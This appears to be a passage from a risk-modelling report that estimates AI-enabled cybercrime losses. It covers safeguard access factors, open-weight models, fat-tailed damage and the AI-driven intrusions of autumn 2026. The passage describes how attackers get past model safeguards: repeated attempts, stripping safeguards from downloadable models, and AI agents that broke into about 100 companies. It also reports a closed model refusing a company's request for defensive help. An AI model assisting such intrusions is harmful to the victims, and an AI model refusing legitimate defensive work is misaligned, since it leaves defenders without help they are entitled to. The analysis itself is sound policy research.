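The access factor should apply only to the risk that AI adds. Gangs that can't get past a model's safeguards can still attack companies in the old way, so their losses stay in the total:

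total loss = baseline + access factor × (loss with AI − baseline)

The table compares this with multiplying the whole loss, using the $102 million and $564 million estimates.

| Access factor | Whole loss multiplied | Only the added loss multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $564 million | $564 million |
| 50% | $282 million | $333 million |
| 20% | $113 million | $194 million |
| 10% | $56 million | $148 million |
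| 0% | $0 | $102 million |

Multiplying the whole loss gives absurd results at the bottom of the table, where good safeguards on one AI system appear to prevent ransomware attacks that involve no AI. Anterola and colleagues avoid this in their own estimate by applying their release multiplier only to the added harm.

The factor is hard to estimate. A developer might find that its safeguards stop 95% of attempts to bypass them, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The same factor is also applied to all gangs, although the ones that get past safeguards are probably more skilled than average and would do more damage with the AI.

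Attackers can also avoid the safeguards by downloading a different model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a SaferAI test in which GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. Even if a downloadable model has safeguards, users can remove them, and the developer cannot recall the model.

Safeguards on a closed model, one that people can use only through its developer, can therefore prevent only the harm that the best downloadable model doesn't already make possible:

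total loss = loss with downloadable model + access factor × (loss with closed model − loss with downloadable model)

Suppose the best downloadable model matches SaferAI's state-of-the-art setting, which gives a loss of $244 million, and the best closed model matches the saturated setting. With an access factor of 10%, the total loss is $276 million, compared with $148 million if no downloadable model existed. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would reduce the $276 million only to $244 million.

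The gap in cyber capability between open-weight and closed models is fairly small. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks.

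Risky Business agreed with Western security agencies in a June newsletter, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that powerful offensive AI could no longer be kept out of the wrong hands. That is probably true in the long run, but a delay still helps. In the example above, perfect safeguards on the closed model prevent $320 million in losses a year. If a downloadable model catches up after six and a half months, the safeguards will have prevented about $170 million in losses in this one scenario, and defenders will have had that time to prepare.

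Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July, a closed model refused the company's request for help, according to Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A complete access factor would have to subtract the help defenders lose from the harm safeguards prevent.

### Fat tails

Murray and colleagues think that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are rare but large enough to make up much of the average. Wealth also has a fat tail, so the richest person in a city can noticeably raise the average.

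A Pareto distribution is a simple way to represent one. If m is the smallest possible loss and α describes how quickly large losses become rare, then:

chance that damage exceeds x = (m / x)^α

mean damage = αm / (α − 1), if α is greater than 1

If m is $300,000 and α is 1.5, the mean loss is $900,000, close to the mean damage in the small-company baseline. About one attack in 190 costs more than $10 million, and these attacks account for 17% of all damage. If α is 1.2 instead, the median loss rises only from $476,000 to $535,000, but the mean doubles to $1.8 million. An analyst with records of a few dozen ordinary attacks could easily miss the difference.

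SaferAI's damage estimates can't have a tail like this because they use PERT distributions, which have a maximum. Experts could allow for extreme losses in their ranges, but Murray and colleagues doubt that people can estimate such losses by intuition. They suggest modelling the tail separately.

A model can account for extreme losses by adding a rare event to the total. A 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, about as much as the small-company ransomware baseline. The chance that no such event happens in ten years is 90%. An analyst who relied on ten years of records without one would therefore estimate a loss of $102 million a year when the true expected loss was $202 million.

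A $10 billion loss among small companies would require an event that hit thousands of them at once, perhaps through software they all use. SaferAI's formula counts separate attacks and gives each the same average damage, so it does not represent one failure that spreads to many victims. Worms can spread this way, and in GovAI's model they cause an expected loss of about $1.7 billion a year even without further AI progress.

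Expected loss is also a poor guide to how much harm people need to prepare for. A crime that costs $100 million every year and a disaster that costs $10 billion once a century have the same expected annual loss. Insurers could cover the first out of ordinary premiums but would need large reserves for the second. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. The probability of losing more than $1 billion in any one year is zero for the crime and 1% for the disaster.

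### Attacks with no baseline

AI may also enable attacks that nobody carries out today. SaferAI's model can't estimate the risk from these attacks because it multiplies a baseline number of attackers, which here is zero. Its method for attributing an increase in risk to each factor also fails, because it divides each factor's new value by its old one, which here means dividing by zero.

If modellers can describe the attack, they can estimate its loss from scratch and add it to the total. For example, if AI led five groups to make two attempts each per year, and each attempt had a 1% chance of causing $500 million in damage, the expected loss would rise by $50 million a year. Every one of those numbers would be a guess, with no past cases to check it against. For attacks that nobody has thought of, Murray and colleagues say that risk modelling would need an entirely different approach.

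There is some support so far for concentrating on familiar crimes. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. However, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. SaferAI's two infrastructure models cover only American electricity companies, and anyone modelling an attack on a British water company would have few past cases to start from.

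Familiar crimes change too. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a gang that was known for both encrypting and stealing data but now increasingly just steals it. The small-company ransomware model covers only attacks that do both, so its loss estimate falls when a gang stops encrypting, even if the gang's victims pay as much as before. Modellers would have to keep revising such scenarios and eventually replace them.

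### Why nine scenarios do not add up

SaferAI's nine results do not add up to a figure for all cybercrime, mainly because the scenarios are narrow. The small-company ransomware model, for example, covers less than 5% of the activity of ten-person gangs, and its $102 million baseline is about 0.02% of the $500 billion that GovAI estimates for cybercrime worldwide.

Widening the scenarios would fill some gaps but create overlaps. The access-broker model already counts damage from ransomware attacks that use stolen login details. Suppose a ransomware model extended to include those attacks estimated losses of $300 million, and the broker model estimated $100 million, $80 million of it from the same attacks. Adding the two would give $400 million instead of the correct $320 million, because the $80 million would be counted twice.

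Even if the scenarios had no gaps or overlaps, only their means could be added to give an expected total loss. Adding medians would give too low a total because the distributions are so lopsided. In the state-of-the-art setting, the top of the 90% range for small-company ransomware is about 200 times the bottom. If the losses followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such wide ranges, the mean would be about 3.6 times the median, and adding nine medians from such distributions would give little more than a quarter of the expected total.

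The uncertainty in total losses also depends on how the scenarios are related. Errors in nine unrelated estimates would partly cancel out, but if AI proved more useful to criminals than expected, losses would probably rise in several scenarios at once. Attackers can also switch between crimes, so some of the growth in one scenario may be offset by a decline in another.

Anterola and colleagues avoid the gaps by starting from a worldwide total, but unlike SaferAI, they do not work through the steps of an attack. Comparing the two approaches on a single crime, such as invoice fraud, would be a useful check on both.

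### The attacks of autumn 2026

In late 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in real AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software built for security testing with cheap downloadable models or with access bought from illegal resellers. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, as the title of the agency's own post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, indicates. The tools could only do what a typical attacker could already do.

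This is consistent with the NCSC's statement three weeks earlier that exploitation had not risen in line with the discovery of flaws, because attackers can use AI more while still relying mostly on weaknesses that defenders have known about for years.

Forlini describes one case reported by Reuters. On 25 September, a hacker directed AI agents at more than 1,200 websites. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, without further help from the hacker. The hacker used models from DeepSeek and Anthropic and paid about $5,000 for them, or about $50 per break-in.

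Faster, more persistent attacks mainly increase the number of attempts per attacker. Lower costs could also draw in more attackers. In SaferAI's results, attempts per attacker never contributed the most to the change in risk. Yet in a few weeks, this hacker's agents made six times as many attempts as a ten-person gang makes in a year under the ransomware baseline. That total also exceeds SaferAI's high estimate of 712 attempts a year for gangs with the most capable AI.

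If each gang in the baseline made 1,200 attempts a year and nothing else changed, the expected loss would be:

10 gangs × 1,200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $614 million a year

That is more than the $564 million that results from setting every factor to its most likely value for the most capable AI. However, each gang would then have about 77 successful attacks a year to turn into ransoms, up from 13, and would need AI to help with the negotiations as well. The case is good evidence that the simulated experts underestimated how far AI can automate breaking in, but weaker evidence about how far it can automate a whole ransomware attack.

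The success rates are not comparable either. The agents got into about 8% of the sites. For its baseline rate of 6.4%, SaferAI counts only attempts on companies with a known unpatched flaw, and an attempt succeeds only if the gang goes on to steal and encrypt the data. By that measure, the agents' success rate could be much higher or much lower than 8%, depending on how many of their targets had such a flaw and how many break-ins led to theft and encryption.

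Counts of attacks can't confirm a dollar estimate, because the damage per attack varies so much. At SaferAI's $815,000 per successful ransomware attack, the 100 break-ins would have cost about $82 million. In another attack by an AI agent, on the coding platform OpenCode in October, the hacker spent money from users' accounts, and some people lost as much as $1,700. At $1,700 each, 100 break-ins would have cost $170,000. Additional attacks may also do less damage than earlier ones. If incidents doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, but the new ones cost $20,000 each instead of $100,000, total damage would rise by only a fifth.

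A count of AI-assisted attacks can also rise because investigators get better at recognising AI or because victims report more incidents. Even a perfect count would include some attacks that the same people would have carried out without AI. To test SaferAI's estimates, researchers would need to know how many attempts failed, what the successful ones cost and how many would have happened without AI. The September case at least provides a count of failures, which modellers lacked when they built the ransomware baseline.

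The autumn attacks may also be weak evidence of what the strongest AI systems of the time could do. Many attackers were using cheap downloadable models, which probably had about the same hacking ability as the best closed models of the spring. On 1 December, the NCSC published a new warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. If downloadable models stay six to seven months behind the best closed models, attackers will be able to use the level of capability described in the warning without safeguards by about mid-2027.
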